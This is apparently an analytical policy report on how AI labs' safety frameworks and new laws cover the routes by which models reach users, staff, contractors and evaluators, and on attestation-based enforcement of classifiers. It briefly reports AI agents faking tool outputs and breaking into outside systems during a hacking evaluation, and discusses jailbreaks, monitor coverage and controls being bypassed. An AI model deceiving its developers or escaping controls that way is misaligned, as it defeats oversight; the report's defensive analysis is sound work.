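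Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can train away its refusals. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can't withdraw the copies or add a filter to them. RAND advises developers to base the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. For many models they don't, and publishing the weights is reasonable.

A developer that thinks a model is safe to offer only behind a blocking classifier can't consistently think the weights are safe to release, because the download doesn't include the classifier.

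## What company safety frameworks cover

A lab usually decides whether to put safeguards on a model by following its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025.

In most frameworks, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to use without extra protection, and tests whether its models have reached it. When one does, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and someone senior decides whether they are good enough.

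The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include blocking classifiers, access controls for users exempt from those classifiers, and security for the model weights. Every three to six months, its experts assess the remaining risk in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic's plans go ahead.

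Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* leaves the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk.

### When the duty begins

The paths a framework covers depend largely on which event triggers its duties. Duties that begin in training should apply to every later path as well, but those that begin at public release don't apply during the weeks when only staff have the model.

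On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. Meta's framework is in its second version. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the table uses the versions that METR compared in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that companies have been updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approach, so some of that wording may have changed.

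| Framework | Before external release | During development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | keep ASL-3 protections on models past the weapons thresholds | delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 | safeguards at the "High" level | security controls at "High", further safeguards at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | conditions for halting | conditions for halting |
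| Meta, version 2 | safeguards at "High" | safeguards at "Critical" |
| xAI, December 2025 | conditions for halting | none |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic promises less in the 2026 rewrite, which separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

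Internal use does not fit fully in either column of the table. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every public model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Only risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research count toward that determination. The policy would not require Anthropic to include an internal model that was much better at biology but no riskier in those two respects. Anthropic has 30 days after its determination to publish an analysis, and staff can use the model in the meantime.

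Meta lists internal deployment as one of five kinds of deployment. Since it promises to deploy dangerous models only with validated safeguards, this could be read strictly as requiring those safeguards from the first day of internal use. But its specific commitment for internal use is weaker, and says that Meta regularly assesses the risk and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate". Meta expects misuse for cyberattacks or weapons mainly after a release, but thinks a loss of control is about as likely inside the company as outside.

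Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security could keep up. Such a pause closes the public paths, but staff can keep working with the withheld models, as they did with Model 2, unless Anthropic also restricts internal use.

### Two frameworks, path by path

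The table below marks a path as explicit if the framework names it, implied if a more general clause would reasonably cover it, and absent otherwise.

| Path | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Meta, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public products | Explicit (section 1): classifiers at least as robust as the first ones | Explicit (3.3): safeguards before release |
| Cloud hosts | Implied (4): an officer reviews major deployment partnerships | Implied (2.1.1): hosting would be part of a "closed release" |
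| Fine-tuning | Absent: section 1 mentions only unauthorised changes to models | Explicit (3.3.1): minor variants keep the original's risk level and safeguards |
| Contractors | Implied (1): access controls for users exempt from classifiers | Implied (2.2.1): reports use evidence from deployments "with fewer mitigations applied" |
| Evaluators | Implied (1): the same access controls | Implied (2.2.1): reports describe the access that evaluators had |
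| Staff | Explicit (3.1): Risk Reports cover some internal models | Explicit (2.2.2): regular assessment of internal use |
| Agents in research runs | Explicit (3.1): Risk Reports cover models used for large-scale autonomous research | Implied (3.3): safeguards if development itself is dangerous |
| Copies of the weights | Explicit (1): security controls against theft | Explicit (3.3): tighter access controls at "High" |

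METR's comparison supports two of these rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which all promise safeguards on deployed models and security for their weights. On staff use, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework and recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

Google DeepMind's framework uses the word "paths" in a different sense. The company sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. These are chains of events in the world, such as a group using a model's advice to build a weapon, rather than routes through the lab's own systems. Analysing the main foreseeable paths is a sensible way to choose thresholds, but it would not be enough for complete mediation, which has to cover every route.

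Several cells are debatable. Anthropic's policy names contractors only in its recommendations to the industry. There, Anthropic advises companies to restrict the ability of "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive, to get around rules on internal use, and to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products. These recommendations are the clearest description of the problem in either framework, but they apply only once AI can automate AI research, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. Someone who counted only Anthropic's own plans and took "trusted users" to mean customers would mark contractors as absent.

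Meta's rule on fine-tuning requires safeguards "at least equivalent" to the original model's, which is better than no rule. But it applies to "non-material" changes, and Meta decides which changes are material. The clause does not distinguish between variants made by Meta and those made by a customer.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd. Meta and OpenAI both have thresholds for them. Anthropic still put cyber classifiers on Fable 5, but no threshold in its policy requires them on any path.

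Meta's wording on protecting model weights becomes weaker as the danger rises. At "High" it promises protections to prevent theft, but at "Critical" it promises to prevent theft insofar as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

### The frameworks and the failures

The evaluators' row is the weakest match for what went wrong in 2026. Access controls determine who may use a model without classifiers, but the break-ins during Irregular's tests came through an open network, and neither framework's clauses on evaluators cover networks. Anthropic put its new rules for evaluators in a separate set of practices.

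The safeguards a framework requires for agents in research runs depend on the level the company assigns to the model. Under the wording METR quotes, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a "High" model, but it needs the other safeguards during development only for a "Critical" one. If OpenAI's research model was at "High" in July, the framework required OpenAI to secure it but not to run classifiers on it. In that case, the failure of the package service breached a requirement that already applied, and a stricter trigger would not have prevented it.

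The contractors' row deserves the most attention, because Anthropic had published a risk rating that depended on it.

### How a path went missing from a risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". At the time, Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off on its human feedback platforms for about nine months. The report described the classifiers, along with offline monitoring, access controls, rewards for finding jailbreaks, threat intelligence, rapid response and security for the model weights, but it didn't establish where each safeguard ran.

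Anthropic organised the report by type of risk and by model. One appendix lists all Claude models in order of release, but none of the public appendices lists the routes by which people reach them. The policy has the same structure, and requires a Risk Report to document the safeguards in place for each model and discuss their effectiveness. An author can honestly meet that requirement for a model with one good classifier and still forget a platform where the classifier is off.

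Anthropic's reasoning about threats probably contributed. In the policy's changelog, it explained why it had excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It argued that the danger was many people having access to unguarded models, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. The gap on the feedback platforms began that month and gave contractors this kind of access without a jailbreak or theft.

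The current policy still describes the danger as coming through the same two routes. It recommends making a strong argument that people won't become much more able to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A rating platform might count as a product surface if the term is read generously, but Anthropic evidently didn't count it as one in February.

An older rule should have caught the problem. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards in different settings. Systems open to general access had to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted people required a combination of access controls and monitoring. The contractors had to belong to one of these groups, but screening was weak at many vendors and there were no alerts, so their access lacked the safeguards required for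 any group. Presumably nobody applied the rule because nobody had asked which group the contractors were in.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) corrected that rating to low only because the gap had been discovered, not because the model had changed or a better jailbreak had been found. The Next Web describes a separate change from very low to low in the same report, for the current risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, and rud.is attributes that change to the cyber incidents.

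Anthropic closed the gap in April. That same month, an outside tip alerted it to contractors misusing a key on the same platforms. Anthropic may well have found one problem while investigating the other, in which case luck played a large part.

The framework helped make the gap public by requiring each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards deviated from the previous report's description. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and it could have tried to describe this case in a vague sentence. thezvi was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but later revised that view, partly because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

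But readers waited about four months. The policy requires an extra analysis between Risk Reports only when a new model is significantly more capable or risky, not when a safeguard turns out to have been off. If an employee reports a breach of the policy that proves real and poses a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell its board and "may" tell the public. Meta's rule is better here because Meta promises to update its published assessment promptly when a change in circumstances, such as a major incident, materially alters it.

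Anthropic revised its policy at least twice between closing the gap and disclosing it. The revisions changed two capability thresholds, the rules for extra analyses, the dates that reports cover and the handling of redactions. None of them added a requirement to list the routes to a model.

### Outside scores

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute in summer 2026. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes.

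METR and the institute appear to disagree about xAI's framework. METR found conditions for halting deployment in it, while the institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. They could both be right, because METR recorded whether a policy contained such a condition, and the institute's experts judged whether it would bind the company. The framework's introduction describes procedures that xAI "may utilize".

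Neither METR's list of common elements nor the institute's grading was likely to reveal a missing path. METR's list has nine elements, such as thresholds, weight security and accountability, and none covers whether safeguards run on every path. The institute grades frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and its experts gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade before Anthropic disclosed the gap.

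A framework can also be a poor guide to what a company does. The institute found that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had published no framework, but credited it with some meaningful protection against threats from internal deployment.

Closer review has a similar limit. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one part of the February report, using some non-public material, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk. That criticism is useful, but the gap was in a different part of the report, and a reviewer who checks an argument about listed safeguards may have no way of knowing that a platform is missing.

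Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, requests it. thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. The article also covers criticism that Anthropic is racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may be the threshold for automated research. If so, the first condition for outside review may now be closer to being met.

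A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review focuses on procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without checking whether the classifiers were on.

### Why the wording is flexible

Anthropic gives two main reasons for avoiding fixed rules. The first is that if one company stops to add safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second is that nobody can predict which tests and safeguards future models will need. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls became too rigid, and now prefers to specify the claims a company must argue for convincingly.

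An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic found that this led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In 2024 it reported that it had once fallen short of the policy by finishing its evaluations three days late in order to do them better.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, adds that the old commitments were never as binding as they looked. Anthropic could always revise them, and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar ones. The defence says the original hope was that a company would hurry to build a protection once it had said a model was unsafe without it.

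Critics reply that a company will find reasons to relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's experts described a "moving goalpost" after four leading companies weakened or dropped promises to pause. thezvi expects labs to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should sometimes honour a rule that now looks silly, even when that puts them at a real disadvantage. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

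Anthropic has good reasons for leaving a classifier's design open, but they are much weaker reasons for not recording where it runs. A list of routes requires no predictions about future models and would give competitors little advantage. The three-day delay shows the benefit of a precise rule, because Anthropic could see that it had broken the rule, by how much and why. The classifiers, however, could stay off for eleven months without breaking any rule that someone was tracking.

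### Whether any framework requires a list

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the governance and thresholds sections of Meta's framework require a list of every route to a model, or evidence that safeguards run on each one. METR's summary of the common elements includes no such requirement for the other companies. Anthropic lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy.

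Two provisions come close to covering every path. One is Meta's risk review for new launches across the company, which "verifies implementation prior to launch". The review checks whether safeguards exist, and it would apply to a new app or API. But a rating platform may never count as a launch, and a review before launch can't detect a setting that someone changes afterwards.

The other is Anthropic's goal of having "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have complete, central records of all its critical development activities, and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic trains its models partly on human feedback, so the records should arguably include the rating platforms. They would not cover customers' traffic through cloud hosts. Anthropic can change its roadmap, so the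 goal is not a firm commitment.

Anthropic has made faster progress on testing how well its classifiers work. In October it reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of biological classifiers. The attacker took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The work is impressive, but it doesn't test whether the classifiers are switched on for every path by which a model reaches users or staff.

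Evidence that a classifier is running can be much simpler. The contractors produced roughly 12 million exchanges a month. Suppose that a working classifier would flag only one exchange in a million. It would then raise about 12 flags a month, and if flags are independent, the chance of seeing none in a month is about

e⁻¹² ≈ 0.000006.

A monthly count of flags for each platform would have exposed the problem within weeks, without anyone reading a conversation, but only if someone had first put the platform on the list.

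According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report shows that roughly half of the tokens from internal agent scaffolds reach the more comprehensive of the company's two monitors at some point. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to publish that share, or to calculate it for any other path.

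## What laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer can rewrite its framework, but the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow the published version. A lab that promises classifiers on a path and leaves them off may therefore be breaking the law.

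The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights and risks from internal use. The ten subjects do not include a list of the routes by which users or staff can reach each model. The law therefore enforces frameworks largely as companies write them, even where the frameworks have gaps.

### When each rule applies

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties below apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

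| Rule | First applies | Main demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | manage severe risks and report serious incidents, with details in a Code of Practice for companies that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | framework, public report on each new model, summaries on internal use, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | much the same, plus registration, with incident reports within 72 hours |
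| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027 | framework, transparency and incident reports, with annual outside audits from 2028 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

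A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 53 would therefore not protect a contractor who reported that a rating platform had no filter.

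In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how such rules treat models that only staff use:

- **Unclear scope:** developers can't always tell whether internal use triggers a duty.
- **One-off compliance:** the rules assume distinct releases, while internal models change continuously.
- **Lack of information:** regulators can't find out independently which internal models exist or what they can do.

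### Which paths count as deployment

In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes third parties who get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Applied to the paths in earlier sections, it gives roughly this result:

| Path | Deployment? | What California requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
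| Public products, API, cloud hosts | yes | public transparency report by the time of release |
| Customer fine-tuning | yes | a further report if the lab releases a "substantially modified" version |
| Contractors who rate answers | probably not | nothing specific to this path |
| Outside evaluators | no | a summary of their involvement, if the lab later releases the model |
| Staff and internal agents | no | confidential summaries of risk assessments |
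| Stored weights | no | a description of security practices for unreleased weights |

Contractors and evaluators, whose access went wrong at Anthropic in 2026, fall between the two main categories, deployment and internal use. They are third parties, but giving them a model doesn't count as deployment. The statute doesn't define "internal use", so a regulator could argue that the term covers rating answers on a lab's own platform, and a lab could argue that it doesn't.

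For staff, the framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper found that New York's law uses the same phrase and that neither law defines it. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Their criticism that the scope is unclear still applies to both laws. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it might not fully cover a copy of a model on a classified government network.

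The EU's AI Act may apply to staff use. It covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", but its rules for general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the market. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes) connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal deployments would qualify. They also think the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. No court has tested these readings.

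### Which failures a lab must report

The state laws count theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a lab that discovered a theft without such harm would have no duty to report it as an incident. The EU's code is stricter, covering serious cybersecurity breaches even when the company never releases the model.

Leaving a filter switched off is not an incident under SB 53 either, unless serious harm follows. The law was in force for the last few months of Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering on its feedback platforms. Whether the gap broke the law depends on what Anthropic's published framework promised for those platforms, but the incident rule did not require the company to report it.

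The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents faked some tool outputs during a test designed to elicit hacking, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that test was also designed to elicit deception.

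### When a changed model counts as new

California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and describes its criteria in its framework.

Neither SB 53 nor Kwon and Casper's account of New York's law specifies which earlier version a lab should compare a model with when deciding whether a change is substantial. Suppose a lab counts a gain of more than five points on a capability test as substantial, and its weekly updates each add one point. No update qualifies if the lab compares each version with the previous week's, but the sixth does if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. Comparing with the last reported version is much better for a continually updated model, for the same reason that a provider should compare a fine-tuned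 variant with the original.

Under the EU's code, a signatory must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools or more computing power for each answer. This would cover some changes that don't alter the weights, such as connecting an internal model to a production cluster. But the provider judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, and can call each small change immaterial.

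California's computing threshold is instead cumulative, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls below the threshold, but if each round of further training uses 10²⁴ more, the sixth round pushes the total above it. A customer that fine-tunes a lab's model becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing power itself, which few would ever do, so any responsibility for customers' variants stays with the lab.

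A distilled model may fall outside the statute altogether, because training it can take far less computing power and the statute doesn't specify whether the original model's training counts towards the total.

### Who checks the internal reports

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the law's final text allows "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing. They say New York's summaries are quarterly and go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

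Both laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results or logs. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal models to include. The EU's code is slightly more specific. It requires a Model Report to describe how a model is used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Kwon and Casper say that regulators get these reports only for models on the market, and otherwise get mainly a high-level framework. But they also argue that internal use often counts as placing a model on the market. If they are right, regulators should get the detailed reports for many internal models too.

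California's emergency office must review incident reports, but the statute does not require it to review the internal summaries and gives it no power to inspect a lab's systems. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab that had honestly forgotten a path might have a defence. Employees who manage these risks can report violations and are perhaps the most likely source of a correction.

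New York has done more to identify the developers it regulates. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Registration identifies the developers but not their internal models. The office that runs the portal hired its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general has since created an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

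States could also compare the safety reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Comparing two reports might expose contradictions between them, but it would not reveal a path that both omit.

Illinois's audits are the biggest change since Kwon and Casper wrote that no state had an independent way to verify these reports. California's abandoned audits would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. If Illinois's audits have the same scope, an auditor could confirm that a lab had fully followed its framework and still miss a platform that the framework didn't mention.

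### Three months with staff, then ten partners

A hypothetical large Californian lab, which also operates in New York, gives its staff a new model on 1 February 2027. They rely on it for most of their coding, and the lab retrains it every week. On 1 May the lab gives the model to ten companies, one of them in Germany, to help secure their software.

| Date | Event | Legal duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
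| 1 January | RAISE Act takes effect | register with New York |
| Before 1 February | lab approves staff use | follow its framework's process for reviewing risks before "extensive" internal use |
| 1 February | staff start work | no public report |
| 10 March | lab finds that a filter was off for two weeks | no incident report unless serious harm followed |
| By about 1 May | reports on internal use fall due | confidential summaries to both states |
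| 1 May | ten partners get the model | public transparency report, and a Model Report under the EU's code if the lab has signed it |
| 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement begins | outside audit |

The regulators could first learn of the model on the day the partners get it. If the quarterly deadline falls at a random point in the three months, the average wait is about 45 days. With a six-month schedule in California, the summary could arrive after the partners had started using the model. The audit requirement begins eleven months after staff first used the model, and an auditor might not look back that far.

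Even after releasing the model to only ten partner companies, the lab must publish a transparency report, because the partners are third parties. The report must give the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and a summary of the lab's risk assessments. If the partners had received the model mainly to evaluate it, the lab would not have to publish a report. Some partners will both use and evaluate the model, and the lab will presumably be the first to judge which purpose is primary.

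### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work as intended, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

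This comes closer to complete mediation than the state laws do, because it covers whether controls are operating. An internal team responsible for checking the controls should have caught a flag that switched off the classifiers for contractors, if someone had told the team about the platform. The controls should also stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways, which would cover evaluations and research runs.

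The companies have since agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start before the companies have set the standards they might audit against, and the audits have no deadline.

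Neither the four layers nor the December commitments specify which logs, settings, contractor platforms or cloud hosts an auditor may inspect. Each company can presumably settle this in its contract with the auditor it pays. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) raises a fair question about who audits the auditors, though she has an interest in strict rules for auditors because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services.

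The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government's framework for testing models was also voluntary and unpublished. But the June export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign employees as well as customers, so the government can apply existing law to internal use when it chooses.

Members of Congress have also proposed several bills, none of which has become law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. It would ban developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but the ban would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would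 set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Whether to regulate internal use

The case for regulating internal use is that harm can start there. Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as one of two main threats from ungoverned internal use. Kwon and Casper add that internal models influence later public ones, so decisions about staff use eventually affect customers. They argue that comparable models should need the same safety and security measures whether the users are staff or customers. This is a good default for everyone except researchers who need the filters off, for whom it is a little too strict.

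The most obvious objection to reports on internal models is that they could reveal trade secrets, such as a lab's research strategy or a new model long before its release. California has largely met this objection by making the summaries confidential and limiting access to officials who need to see them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could also report computing use as proportions instead of absolute amounts. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets. An AI regulator would need similar security and expertise, which a newly staffed state office may take years to build.

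Rules could also hinder research. A model that writes training code is doing work while also being studied, so any line between research and use will be somewhat arbitrary. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work that the company relies on, or on the total computing power spent running it. Total computing power is easier to verify but is a poor measure of danger, since a million routine bug fixes could use more computing power than one serious attempt to design a pathogen. A lighter rule could let researchers try any checkpoint as long as the lab logged its use.

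Cost is a better objection to frequent testing than to reporting. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that complex tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They propose reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, which seems affordable for companies with revenue above $500 million. The penalties are also modest for these companies, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest fines that grow with revenue.

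Measurement is the hardest problem, because nobody has a dependable test for how dangerous an internal model is, and the benchmarks labs use may stop distinguishing between the best models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep capability scores out of a statute, but a law could still require labs to list routes and safeguards, which can be done without measuring a model's abilities.

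## What a verifiable trusted base for release would require

A lab that listed every route to its models would still have to show that the safeguards on those routes run. That depends on its trusted base, which includes people as well as hardware and software. If the policy is that nobody without an exemption gets answers from a certain model unless the biological classifier is running, the base includes everyone and everything that could run the model without the classifier, switch the classifier off, or let someone falsely pass as exempt.

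### What the base contains today

At a lab that works in the ways earlier sections described, the base is roughly this:

| Part of the base | How its failure could break the policy |
| --- | --- |
| Cluster software | starts a job that loads the weights directly |
| Identity systems | accept a stranger as an exempt researcher |
| Serving code | sends a request to the model without calling the classifier |
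| Classifier and its settings | approve what they should block, or don't run |
| Cloud hosts | change the software on their own servers |
| Build systems | put altered code into production |
| Administrators | can change any of the above |

Labs don't publish the size of this base, but it must be very large. The servers almost certainly run Linux, whose kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than Anderson's panel thought anyone could analyse completely. The software also changes every day, so an analysis that took three months would be out of date by the time it was finished.

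Whoever writes the software is also part of the trusted base, and at Anthropic that includes Claude. Anderson worried about a "trap door", a hidden way in that a programmer installs and someone opens by typing a particular string. Vetting the application's programmers didn't remove the danger, because the trap door could be in the software the application runs on.

Nobody can verify everything a model's release depends on, so the practical aim is to move most of it out of the trusted base. A lab can try to design the system so that a flaw in the cluster software or a careless administrator can stop the model from answering but can't make it answer unfiltered.

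### Attestation and confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights and prompts while a server is using them, which ordinary encryption can't do. The server processes them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The machine's operating system can't read the TEE's memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it.

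The hardware can also produce evidence of what is running in the TEE, which is called attestation. It computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only genuine hardware should hold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could use this to control who opens a model's weights:

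1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. A server starts the serving software inside a TEE.
3. The software makes a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the software's fingerprint and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
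5. If they match, the key service locks the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it over.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

If the approved software includes the classifier and never releases an answer without it, a server that lacks the classifier can't open the weights.

Both the graphics processors (GPUs) and the ordinary processor (CPU) in the server need confidential computing. The model runs mostly on GPUs, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that prompts and weights pass through their memory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the CPU handles them too. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. A frontier model usually runs on many GPUs at once, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the links between GPUs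 out of their design.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code should be trusted. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, takes up this problem. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The cleanest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and get identical programs.

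NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other threats that attested hosting doesn't protect against, including flawed serving code, a corrupt administrator of the key service, physical attacks, and side channels (leaks through things like timing). Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a thief with the hardware's signing key could forge attestations. They also warn that if a lab finds a flaw in one software version but forgets to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker can run it and get the key from the key service.

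Cryptography could in principle replace trust in the hardware, but the methods are far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that runs a language model on data without decrypting it. The system produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take over 40 minutes. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* reports that proving cryptographically which model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

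### A design in seven parts

A lab could combine attestation with controls that earlier sections discussed:

| Part | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed inventory of checkpoints | a server is running the weights that the lab tested | copies saved outside the system |
| Keys only for approved software on attested hardware | whatever opened the weights was approved code | flaws in the code or the hardware |
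| One inference service with no exempt flags | every request to the service met the same gate | wrong judgements by the classifier |
| Refusal when a policy or log is missing | every answer has a rule and a record behind it | outages, and pressure to get round them |
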